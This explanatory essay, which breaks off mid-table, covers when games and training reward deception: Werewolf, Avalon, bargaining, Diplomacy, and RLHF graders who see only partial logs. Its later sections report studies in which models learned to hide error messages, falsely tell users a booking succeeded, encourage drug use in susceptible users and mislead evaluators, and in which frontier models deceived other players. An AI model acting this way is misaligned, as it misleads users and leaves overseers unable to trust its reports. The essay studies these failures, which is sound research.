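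The preparation can be very long. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the deceiver has only five actions and earns nothing for 12,900 rounds. The opponent then falls into a trap, and the deceiver makes all of its profit in round 12,901. A learner that judged each move by its immediate reward would have no reason to start the preparation.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding a sequence of moves whose payoff is within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every game unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a zero-sum game. Each of the player's moves sets a variable to true or false, and the opponent makes the move the player is trying to induce only if the settings satisfy every condition in the puzzle.

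This gives limited protection to an opponent who counts past moves, because the result concerns the hardest cases as games grow. When there are few actions, a computer can find the optimal sequence exactly by working through the possible totals. If the opponent remembers only recent moves, another of their algorithms guarantees the player at least half of the best payoff. They also give a method for a player who doesn't know which of several counting rules the opponent uses, provided a neutral move can clear the opponent's memory.

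Ahmadi and colleagues generated games with random payoffs between −1 and 1, 500 for each setting, to see how common the bonus is. In zero-sum games the average bonus was substantial and increased with the number of actions. When they drew the two players' payoffs independently, so that some outcomes suited both, the bonus was consistently small. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They conclude that deception tends to help in competition and adds little where players can cooperate.

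The size of the bonus in zero-sum games probably depends a lot on the choice of opponent. Anyone who knows the rule can predict an opponent who never randomises, whereas an opponent who played the equilibrium strategy would concede no bonus in these games. Ahmadi and colleagues point to earlier work by Yishay Mansour and co-authors that identifies learning rules offering the same protection in other games, where they limit a manipulative player to what the best announced strategy would have earned.

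## Hidden teams and bargaining

Many of the games that developers use to teach or test social skill in language models are hidden-role games or bargaining games. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, players belong to secret teams. In bargaining games, each side usually knows what a deal is worth to itself but not to the other side. Optimal play requires deception in only some of these games, although both kinds have a reputation for rewarding liars.

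### Wolves who only imitate

In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and know one another. The rest are villagers, who know only their own role. Each day all the players talk and then vote to eliminate someone, whose role becomes public. Each night the wolves eliminate a villager. Each side wins by eliminating everyone on the other side.

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, found the villagers' best strategy for the simplest version of the game, in which no villager has special information. Every player writes down a random number, and all of them reveal their numbers together so that no wolf can see the others' first and choose one that points to a villager. They add the numbers and divide by the number of players, and the remainder determines who is eliminated. While villagers hold the majority and vote this way, each player is equally likely to be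 eliminated, whatever the wolves do. No other plan works better for the villagers, because under any plan the wolves can behave exactly as villagers would.

With five players and one wolf, the first vote misses the wolf with probability 4/5. Three players remain after the night, and the second vote misses with probability 2/3, so the wolf wins 8/15 of games, or about 53 per cent. In *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, Migdał (2010) worked out the general formula and found that an odd number of players favours the wolves, so adding five villagers to a game of four raises a lone wolf's chances from 37.5 to 40.6 per cent. Simulations by Braverman and colleagues suggest that only about 64 wolves among 10,000 players would win half the time.

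A wolf in this version has to hide its role but doesn't have to say anything false. It writes a random number and votes for the player the total selects. If the villagers ask each player's role and would act on a confession, however, the wolf has to lie. But every player answers "villager", so in the game of five each player's chance of being the wolf stays at one in five. The lie therefore misleads nobody by Fallis and Lewis's standard, but it is deceptive by Sobel's because the villagers would have believed a confession. If the villagers kept to the random vote whatever they heard, even a confession would not hurt the wolf's chances.

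Imitation is harder when the hidden player has a task to complete. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game without speech in which a "red" soldier must find and shoot a general whom "blue" soldiers are trying to rescue. They rewarded some red agents for actions that would make an observer using Bayes's rule think they were less likely to be red. Suppose red soldiers take a certain action 10 per cent of the time, and an observer who doesn't know the soldier's team expects it 20 per cent of the time. Seeing the action halves the observer's estimate of the probability that the soldier is red, and the agent earns a bonus proportional to log 2. The bonus made the agents more deceptive and improved their play, so deception helps in this game, but the experiment cannot show that every good strategy needs it.

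### When a villager has something to tell

Most versions of Werewolf include a seer, a villager who learns one player's role each night. Suppose only the seer, an ordinary villager and one wolf remain, and the seer has just identified the wolf. Each writes a statement, and all three reveal them at the same time. The ordinary villager believes a player who claims to be the seer if nobody contradicts the claim, but guesses if two players claim to be the seer and accuse each other.

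A wolf who writes "I'm a villager" is certain to lose. It can win only by claiming to be the seer and accusing someone else. If it accuses the ordinary villager, that villager knows the accusation is false, and the wolf loses. If it accuses the seer, the villager sees two matching claims, so the villager's belief in the real seer falls from certainty to one half, and the villager guesses wrong half the time. The wolf does not know which opponent is which, so the lie wins 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of games. Every best reply to these opponents includes the lie, so optimal play requires deception here.

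A wolf who could read the seer's pad before writing would always accuse the right player and win half the time. Making everyone speak at the same time halves the value of the lie but does not remove the incentive to lie.

Villagers can remove more of that incentive by choosing a better procedure. Braverman and colleagues devised one for a game with a single seer, whom they call a detective. The detective stays quiet for many rounds while collecting the names of villagers. The detective then sends the list privately to everyone on it and asks the group to eliminate the detective, which proves that the list is genuine. After that, the listed villagers coordinate their votes in secret. If several players claim to be the detective, the group eliminates all of them, so no wolf gains by making the claim. The wolves go back to imitating ordinary villagers, and the detective must also pass for one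 until the list is ready.

Adding one detective means that the wolves must make up a fixed share of the players to keep a reasonable chance of winning, where previously a number close to the square root of the total was enough. If players can send private messages, the villagers' chance of winning approaches certainty as the wolves' share shrinks. Otherwise, the detective has to wait until they have identified more than half of the survivors as villagers and then publish the list. Braverman and colleagues could guarantee only that this sometimes works.

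Language models playing as villagers also benefit, on balance, from sharing what they know, even though the wolves can lie during discussion. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had models play the same deals of Werewolf with and without discussion in *SocialGym*, a suite of 22 games for language models. Without discussion, the wolves' share of wins rose from 56 to 73 per cent. Seers still voted for a wolf 60 per cent of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53 to 40 per cent, about the same as random voting. When players had a private turn to reason in place of discussion, the wolves still won 69 per cent of games, so most of the villagers' loss came from no longer hearing one another.

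### Optimal play with secret teams

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general definition of optimal play in such games. In a hidden-role equilibrium, the uninformed majority chooses the joint strategy, including a way of communicating, that does best against a minority who know that strategy and make the most damaging reply. Nash equilibrium is too weak because it considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so a team could be stuck with a poor plan that no member can improve alone. The majority has to choose first because, if the minority did, the majority could agree on a long random password and expose everyone who failed to say it.

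Carminati and colleagues show that if a trusted mediator exists, the majority loses nothing by reporting to it honestly. Hidden opponents can report anything, but a report that no loyal player could have made would expose them. Cryptographic protocols can replace the mediator if the players have private channels and fewer than half of them are hidden opponents.

In a game with five players, one of them a secret saboteur, the loyal players' chance of winning depends heavily on how they can communicate. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and the loyal players win only if all five choices match. If they can talk only in public, the saboteur hears any plan, and the loyal players win 1/16 of games. With private channels, they win 1/6. If all talk is public but the players choose in turn, the loyal players can win at least 1/10, because when the saboteur chooses first, the others can agree on a number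 after that choice is fixed.

Even a little extra information can make the minority's lies useless. Suppose two loyal players and a spy elect a leader, and the loyal side wins if the leader is loyal. If the loyal players hold identical cards, the spy claims to hold one too, and the loyal players can do no better than elect someone at random and win 2/3 of the time. Suppose instead that one loyal card is marked A and the other B, and everyone announces their mark. If the spy copies one mark, the player who announces the other must be loyal. If the spy announces neither, the players who announce A and B must both be loyal. The loyal side can therefore always win, whatever the spy announces.

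Carminati and colleagues also solved small versions of Avalon, in which loyal players try to complete three missions and hidden spies can sabotage any mission they join. With three loyal players and two spies, the loyal side wins 30 per cent of games. If one of the loyal players is Merlin, who knows who the spies are, this rises to 67 per cent, even though the spies can then also win by identifying Merlin at the end. In this version the loyal side always completes its missions, so the spies can win only by guessing which of the three loyal players is Merlin. Nothing they say can improve their chances, so the player who most needs to hide their identity is Merlin, not a spy. In another version, where Merlin cannot see either spy, the spies have an optimal strategy in which they never claim to be Merlin and act like ordinary loyal players.

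Spies who fail to imitate loyal players do badly. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write strategy guides for The Resistance, which is Avalon without the special roles. One guide told spies to sabotage every mission that both of them joined, which exposed both. Spies who used it won one game in 60, while spies without a guide won a third of theirs.

The Avalon solutions rely on protocols that people do not use when they play in person, and Carminati and colleagues expect optimal communication to bear little resemblance to natural language. When language models argue openly about who the wolf is, the game is closer to the example with the pads, where false claims do help.

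### Shading a price

In bargaining, people often ask for more than they would accept or offer less than they would pay. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this in 1983 with a simple auction. A buyer values an item at *v*, and parting with it costs the seller *c*. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between.

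In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The asks then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, so a bid of *b* in that range succeeds with probability 3/2 × (*b* − 1/4). When it does, the average price is 3*b*/4 + 1/16. The buyer's expected profit is therefore

3/2 × (*b* − 1/4) × (*v* − 3*b*/4 − 1/16),

which is highest when *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

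A buyer who values the item at 0.75 bids about 0.58. This buyer trades half the time and makes an average profit of 0.25 per trade, or 0.125 when counting the times no trade occurs. An honest bid of 0.75 would succeed three times in four, but the average profit would fall to 0.125 per trade, or 0.094 overall.

Bidding 0.58 is called shading. It is not a lie, because the bid is an offer to pay up to 0.58, which the buyer will honour. It does not deceive either, because anyone who knows the formula can work back from 0.58 to 0.75. Saying "I can't go above 0.58", however, would misstate the buyer's reservation price, the most the buyer would pay. The auction does not require such statements, because there is an equilibrium in which both sides ignore them. If the rules asked for the buyer's "true value" instead of a bid, answering 0.58 would be a lie, though it still wouldn't mislead anyone who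 knew the formula.

Bargaining can require deception when one side responds to the other's earlier choices. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value an item at 3 or 1, and a seller with no costs must open at a list price of 2. If the buyer refuses, the seller names a final price. If high-value buyers always accepted the list price, a refusal would reveal a low value and the seller would drop to 1. High-value buyers would then do better to refuse. If they always refused, the seller would charge 3, so they would do better to accept the list price.

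In equilibrium, half of the high-value buyers refuse. One in three refusals then comes from a high-value buyer, so the seller earns an average of 1 by charging a final price of 3, the same as from a certain sale at 1. The seller charges each price half the time, which makes refusing worth 1 to a high-value buyer, the same as accepting. These refusals are bluffs in Sobel's sense, even though no one says anything false, and every equilibrium of this game includes them.

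### Honest trade and efficient trade

Shading makes some worthwhile deals fail. A buyer who values the item at 0.6 and a seller whose cost is 0.5 would both gain by trading at 0.55. But in the auction equilibrium the buyer bids 0.48 and the seller asks 0.58, so they don't trade. Trade happens only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. On average, the traders gain 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84 per cent.

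Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer's and a seller's values are private and their ranges overlap, no trading rule can complete every worthwhile deal unless someone forces people to take part or subsidises the trades.

Honesty is optimal under a rule where both sides state their values and trade whenever the buyer's is higher, with the buyer paying the seller's stated cost and the seller receiving the buyer's stated value. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both tell the truth and every worthwhile deal goes through. But the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and someone else must supply the difference, which averages 1/6 per pair, as much as the entire gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other payments could achieve this without a deficit.

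Under the theorem, bargainers can still trade honestly without a subsidy, but not with full efficiency. A mediator could ask both sides for their true values and then shade them on their behalf, completing a deal whenever *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, at a price of (*v* + *c*)/3 + 1/6. Each side would then do best by telling the truth, provided it expected the other to do so. The result is the same as in the auction, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised rule achieves larger gains with these values. A fixed price of 1/2 that each side accepts or rejects also makes honesty optimal, but it captures only 75 per cent of the gains.

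### Promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines bargaining with shifting alliances. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. They need one another's help to gain territory, but nothing enforces a promise. Players can also ignore promises, and some people play a version with no talking at all. No one has solved the full game, so we don't know whether optimal play requires false promises.

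In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, which it built to play against people in the version of Diplomacy that allows talking. A planning module predicted the other players' moves, partly from their messages, and chose Cicero's own. A language model trained on human games then wrote messages to fit those plans, and filters discarded many of the bad ones. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of people who had played more than one game.

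Cicero's developers intended its messages to match its plans at the time, but it could change its plans later and break a promise. Peter Park and co-authors argued in a 2023 survey of AI deception that Cicero's deception went beyond such changes of plan. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. If Cicero still planned to help Germany when it wrote to England, the message was a lie. Cicero's results show that a program designed to avoid deliberate lies can beat most human players, but they don't show that it always avoided such lies or that a more deceptive program would have done worse.

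### Which of SocialGym's games require deception

SocialGym's 22 games fall into five families. The rules determine every result, and He and colleagues suggest that such results could serve as training rewards. The classification below is based on the games' structure because most of these exact versions have no published solution.

| Family | Games | Does optimal play require misleading signals? |
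|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Minority Game, Rock-Paper-Scissors | No. Players have no private facts, though some games reward unpredictability |
| Economic | Public Goods, Centipede, Bargaining | No. Players send no messages and have no private values to hide |
| Economic | Bohnanza | Unclear. Players hold private cards and talk freely, but trades can help both sides |
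| Bluffing | Liar's Dice, Skull, Coup, Sheriff of Nottingham | Probably. Players have private facts, opposed interests and claims or bids with consequences |
| Hidden-role | Werewolves, Resistance, Chameleon, Spyfall, Undercover, Insider | The minority must usually imitate the majority. Whether it must also make false claims depends on what the majority knows and how it communicates |
| Social strategy | Survivor, Dead Last | Unclear. Players can break promises, but hold no private facts beyond their intentions |

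Despite its name, SocialGym's Bargaining would give a model trained on it no practice at the kind of deception people usually associate with bargaining. Two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and both know everything about the game except what the other will do, so the model would have no reservation price to misstate.

Whether a player needs to deceive to win also depends on the opponents. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants try to get contraband past an inspector and may offer bribes. In He and colleagues' tournament, two models ranked first and second while smuggling contraband in only 2 and 6 per cent of their bags. They also inspected most of the bags that came with a bribe, which may explain much of their success.

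Players could also keep promises and win in Survivor and Dead Last, where they form alliances and vote one another out. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating across the two games. After declaring an alliance, it spared the ally in its next vote 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for random voting.

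## Graders who see only part of the work

Training can reward deception even when there is no opponent. A model that tries to book a flight receives the result, but the person grading the conversation may see only the model's account of it. This makes the model a sender with private information and the grader a receiver whose belief sets the reward. Their interests conflict because the model scores well whenever the grader believes the work succeeded, whether or not it did.

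### Observed and true return

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the chatbot to get high scores from it. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything the AI does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people see only part of it.

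In their model, the true return of a piece of work is the total reward it deserves by the grader's own standards. The grader sees only a partial record, such as a log, and forms a belief about what happened. The observed return is the average true return across everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the grader thinks each possibility is. If the same events always leave the same record, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the observed return, apart from a constant. It therefore selects the policy whose work looks best to the grader on average.

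A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its work looks better than it is, counting work that looks worse as zero. The underestimation error is the reverse. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a larger overestimation error and a higher observed return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a smaller underestimation error but a lower true return. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next week.

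Leaving ties aside, they prove that if RLHF selects a suboptimal policy, that policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the best one. The selected policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the gap between its two returns must be larger. That gap equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the overestimation error must be higher or the underestimation error must be lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the gap must grow by at least as much as the true return falls.

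### Hiding an error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward and installing CUDA adds another 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can add a few characters to the command to suppress error messages. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts 1 more, and that the CUDA installation works half the time.

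If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there, for a true return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a true return of −5. A grader who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. The grader values a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding the failure raises the estimate by 2 points. Successful installations look the same under either policy and are worth 11.

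| Policy | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an overestimation error of 1.5. It is also required deception, because no policy that shows its errors scores as well with this grader. Showing errors would score better only if the grader thought that more than five in six of these logs with no visible errors came from failed attempts.

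But a suspicious grader creates a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the grader thinks 90 per cent of silent logs hide a failure. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, but the grader values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying CUDA and showing any errors averages −2.5. RLHF therefore selects this second policy, which usually fails, because visible errors show the grader that the agent isn't hiding a failure. This problem is called overjustification. When the chance that CUDA installs is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy.

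A trusting grader can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In another example, the log records failures but not successes. The agent has 1 point from the first package and can attempt a second, which earns 5 points if it succeeds and loses 1 point if it fails. Attempts succeed half the time, so the average total is 3 points for trying and 1 point for skipping. Skipping leaves no failure in the log, so a grader who is 90 per cent sure that no recorded failure means success values skipping at 5.5 points.

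A training method could sometimes correct for this if it was given exactly what the grader would believe after each log. Lang and colleagues' method found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one. It failed in the case shown in the table because the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the grader's choices cannot be used to tell how the two kinds of installation differ in value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea. If a person approves because they think a robot grasped a ball, training should credit the grasp and not what the robot actually did.

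### When the grader rewards clean logs

Suppose one policy completes 70 per cent of its tasks and shows its errors, while another completes 50 per cent and hides its errors. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, their true returns are 0.7 and 0.5. A grader who gives 1 point for every log that shows no errors scores them at 0.7 and 1, and so ranks the worse policy higher.

Giving fewer points for clean logs does not help, because the second policy produces one every time. The grader could instead check a fraction *a* of clean logs and give −1 for each hidden failure. The second policy then averages

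0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2*a*) = 1 − *a*,

so the honest policy scores higher once the grader checks more than 30 per cent.

This still doesn't make honesty optimal. A third policy could complete 70 per cent of its tasks and hide its failures, and it would outscore the honest policy unless the grader checked more than half of the clean logs.

| Policy | True return | No checks | 40% checked | 60% checked |
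|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes 70%, shows errors | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Completes 50%, hides errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Completes 70%, hides errors | 0.7 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The grader could also ignore the logs and verify whether each task succeeded. The scores would then equal the true returns, but the honest policy would score the same as the one that completes 70 per cent and hides its errors, so the reward would not encourage the model to keep reporting failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) tested this with models that had learned to report failure on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When further training rewarded only verified success, their failure reporting was unstable.

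A grader who knew how each policy behaves could value its logs correctly on average without checking them. Half of the second policy's clean logs hide a failure, so the grader would value each one at 0.5. The mechanic's customer was protected in the same way. Lang and colleagues prove that observed and true return are always equal if the grader knows the policy exactly and reasons by Bayes's rule. They call this assumption unrealistic, and it is especially hard to meet in training because the policy keeps changing. A reward model fitted to earlier judgements is more like the frozen partner in the adviser game, which never learns to discount the messages it receives.

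### Experiments with limited evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Two reward models based on human judgements scored these arguments in separate runs. In the other task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

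People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, although accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent. For wrong answers about stories, it rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with the other. The trained models invented more convincing evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

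Later work casts doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the story's opening, which in about 87 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate.

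They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern did not return, so the missing text doesn't explain everything. The programming result is less affected, although the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The story experiments are still an extreme example of Lang and colleagues' point. The model could not find the right answer and the grader could not check it, so the main way left to raise the score was to argue more persuasively. The experiments provide much less evidence about RLHF when the model and the grader both have the information they need.

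Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and note that training on user feedback has caused such problems in deployed systems. Carroll had already co-led an experiment on that kind of training, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to make a booking, but the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

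The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use in users who rewarded it. This happened even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, and the model still treated the others appropriately. A chatbot that can recognise susceptible users from the conversation can tailor its messages to them, unlike the hider, who has to use the same message for all ten guessers. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change, so a developer relying on them could have missed the problem.

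Because Williams and colleagues simulated the users, their results show what such feedback would teach a model, not how often real users give it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also trained their models on simulated feedback but tested them on 200 people. The participants asked a shopping assistant about products whose features they could not see. One version of the assistant had learned from ratings that simulated buyers gave before finding out whether a product met their needs, and the other from ratings they gave afterwards.

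| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants seemed equally good until participants learned what they had bought. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on early ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had it, while the other assistant said none did.

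### Deception or a flawed score

A model can exploit a bad scoring rule without deceiving anyone. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a video game that earned points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly, in plain view of anyone watching.

*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* (2025) describes five "vulnerability games" with flaws involving proxy metrics, tool use or a model's evaluation of its own work. Models consistently learned to exploit the flaws, which increased their reward but reduced correctness or safety, and the strategies transferred to new tasks. The title calls this behavior deceptive, but by Sobel's definition exploiting a metric is deceptive only if it affects what someone believes.

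By that standard, a program that passes two easy tests and fails the rest is not deceptive if only an automatic scorer is involved. It is deceptive if a person takes the passes as evidence that the program works and the model could have pointed out what the program gets wrong. The false booking confirmation is both a lie and deceptive, since the model had already received the error message. Talking the user out of the trip can be deceptive without any false statements if it hides the failed attempt.

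The wrong answers about shortened stories are harder to classify. A model that had no way to know the right answer wasn't lying when it chose the wrong one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for statements made without regard to whether they are true, and in its experiments RLHF made such statements considerably more common. An invented quotation from the story is closer to deception than a wrong answer alone, because it misleads the reader about the evidence even if the model doesn't know which answer is right.

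A model's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of whether the model intends to deceive. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in private, the models showed some willingness to manipulate users but almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice.

The distinction also affects whether developers can catch the problem. If a model merely exploits a score, a person who looks at its output can usually see that the output is bad and reject it. Wen and colleagues point out that developers can't rely on such spot checks once a model has learned to mislead people, because the developers may be misled too.

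## How models behave in environments that reward deception

Some released language models deceive in games that nobody has trained them to play. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models available in September 2026. Four players choose among four rooms, three with food and one called the death room. A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two players in the same food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. A player who enters the death room loses a point. One player, the informed player, knows which room is the death room. The others don't know that anyone has this information.

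The scoring gives the informed player a modest reason to mislead. If everyone avoids the death room, four players must share three food rooms. At best, two score 2 and two score 1, an average of 1.5. If an uninformed player enters the death room, the other three can each take a food room alone and score 2.

The instructions never mentioned deception, but they told every player to maximise its score and told the informed player that its knowledge was secret. Each model was the informed player in 49 games. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6 per cent of them, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in all of them. The average across all models was 73 per cent. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another player, and Grok 4.6 usually stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone there. Only one of the 392 games was categorised as deception by a false statement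 about a room or about the player's own knowledge. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception when the informed player does nothing to help the others. This is close to Sobel's test, because the informed player could always have warned them.

Honest players did about as well as deceptive ones, partly because the other players often doubted honest warnings. The informed player ended up alone in a food room in 91 per cent of games. Even when that player named the death room outright, someone entered it in 81 per cent of games, compared with 95 per cent otherwise. Players who questioned an honest warning entered the death room 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who didn't.

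A model could not have known in advance that the others would ignore a warning, and honesty did hurt a model's results more when the others believed it. Casey and colleagues used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, to make an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. At the strongest setting, its deception rate fell from 86 per cent to zero and nobody entered the death room. But the model was alone in a food room in only 27 per cent of games, down from 80 per cent. Its slow responses may explain part of this, since the others could act on its warning before it had claimed a room.

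Deception depended more on what the listeners knew than on the stakes. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only one model's behaviour. Telling all the players that one of them knew which room it was sharply reduced deception in six of the eight models, from 90 per cent to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100 to 18 per cent for Claude Opus 5. This fits the theory of disclosure, since silence conceals less once listeners know that someone is informed. Some of the remaining deception took the form of lies. The number of games in the false-statement category rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed player denied having the information.

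A panel of three other models labelled each message without knowing who was informed, and fixed rules turned the labels into the categories used for these rates. Human annotators agreed with 85 per cent of the results in a sample of 24 games, which is enough to trust the large differences between models but not the small ones.

### Honest in one game and not in another

A model's deception rate in one game is a poor predictor of its rate in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six well-known games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. All the agents knew the payoffs, so each could hide only its intentions.

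Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents kept all 1,000 of their announcements in Weakest Link, where players gain by coordinating and the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. They broke 62 per cent of their announcements in Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT-5.2 broke 15 per cent of its announcements in Weakest Link and 97 per cent in Diner's Dilemma.

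In Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill. Ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one always raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each other diner's by 1.2. A diner who cares only about their own payoff should therefore order the expensive dish, whatever anyone announces. If all five do so, each earns 2, whereas each would earn 3 if all five ordered the cheap dish.

GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98 per cent of their announcements, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99. Counting broken announcements therefore doesn't distinguish selfish play from cooperative play.

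When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, about nine in ten of their first-round announcements were false, but by the fourth round all of them were true. The agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 in every round, so lying had not increased their earnings.

A Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other models exploit this. A simpler possible explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others say. If the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds. When it played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish nearly every time, even though the copies had announced the expensive one.

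In the games where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaks already appeared in the agents' private plans. This is weaker evidence of premeditation than it looks, because the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which hints that the answers might differ. A companion study of single-round games, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), avoids this problem by assigning the announcements, so the model decides only whether to keep them. The researchers also worked out beforehand which broken promises would be profitable.

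### Training a haggler

To find out what reward adds, researchers have to train a model and compare it with the original. The models trained in the experiments below have 4 to 14 billion parameters and are much less capable than those in *Four Bridges*.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over groceries. In each round, the buyer and the seller both name a price and send a message. Trades follow the rule in Chatterjee and Samuelson's auction. If the rounds run out without a trade, both get nothing.

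Released models bargained dishonestly without profiting from it. GPT-5.2, which could see the messages and both sides' true values, judged honesty on a scale from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for helping the other side against one's own interest, with 2 for withholding information without misleading. When only one side knew both values, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 in all five models tested. In theory, the informed side should get most of the gain, but it got the smaller share. For example, an informed Claude Opus 4.7 seller got 28 per cent of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, while its uninformed buyer got 69 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side gave way to the other side's bold opening offers.

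They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, using its share of that gap as the reward. If rice costs the seller $1.60 and is worth $2.60 to the buyer, a price of $1.90 gives the buyer a reward of 0.7 and the seller 0.3. The reward had no term for honesty or dishonesty. The model being trained was told both values, while its opponent, a frozen copy of the original model, was told only its own.

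The table shows how far training moved the price in the trained side's favour, as a share of the gap, under two learning methods, GRPO and CISPO.

| Trained side and method | Price shift when only the trained side knows both values | Price shift when both sides know both values | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
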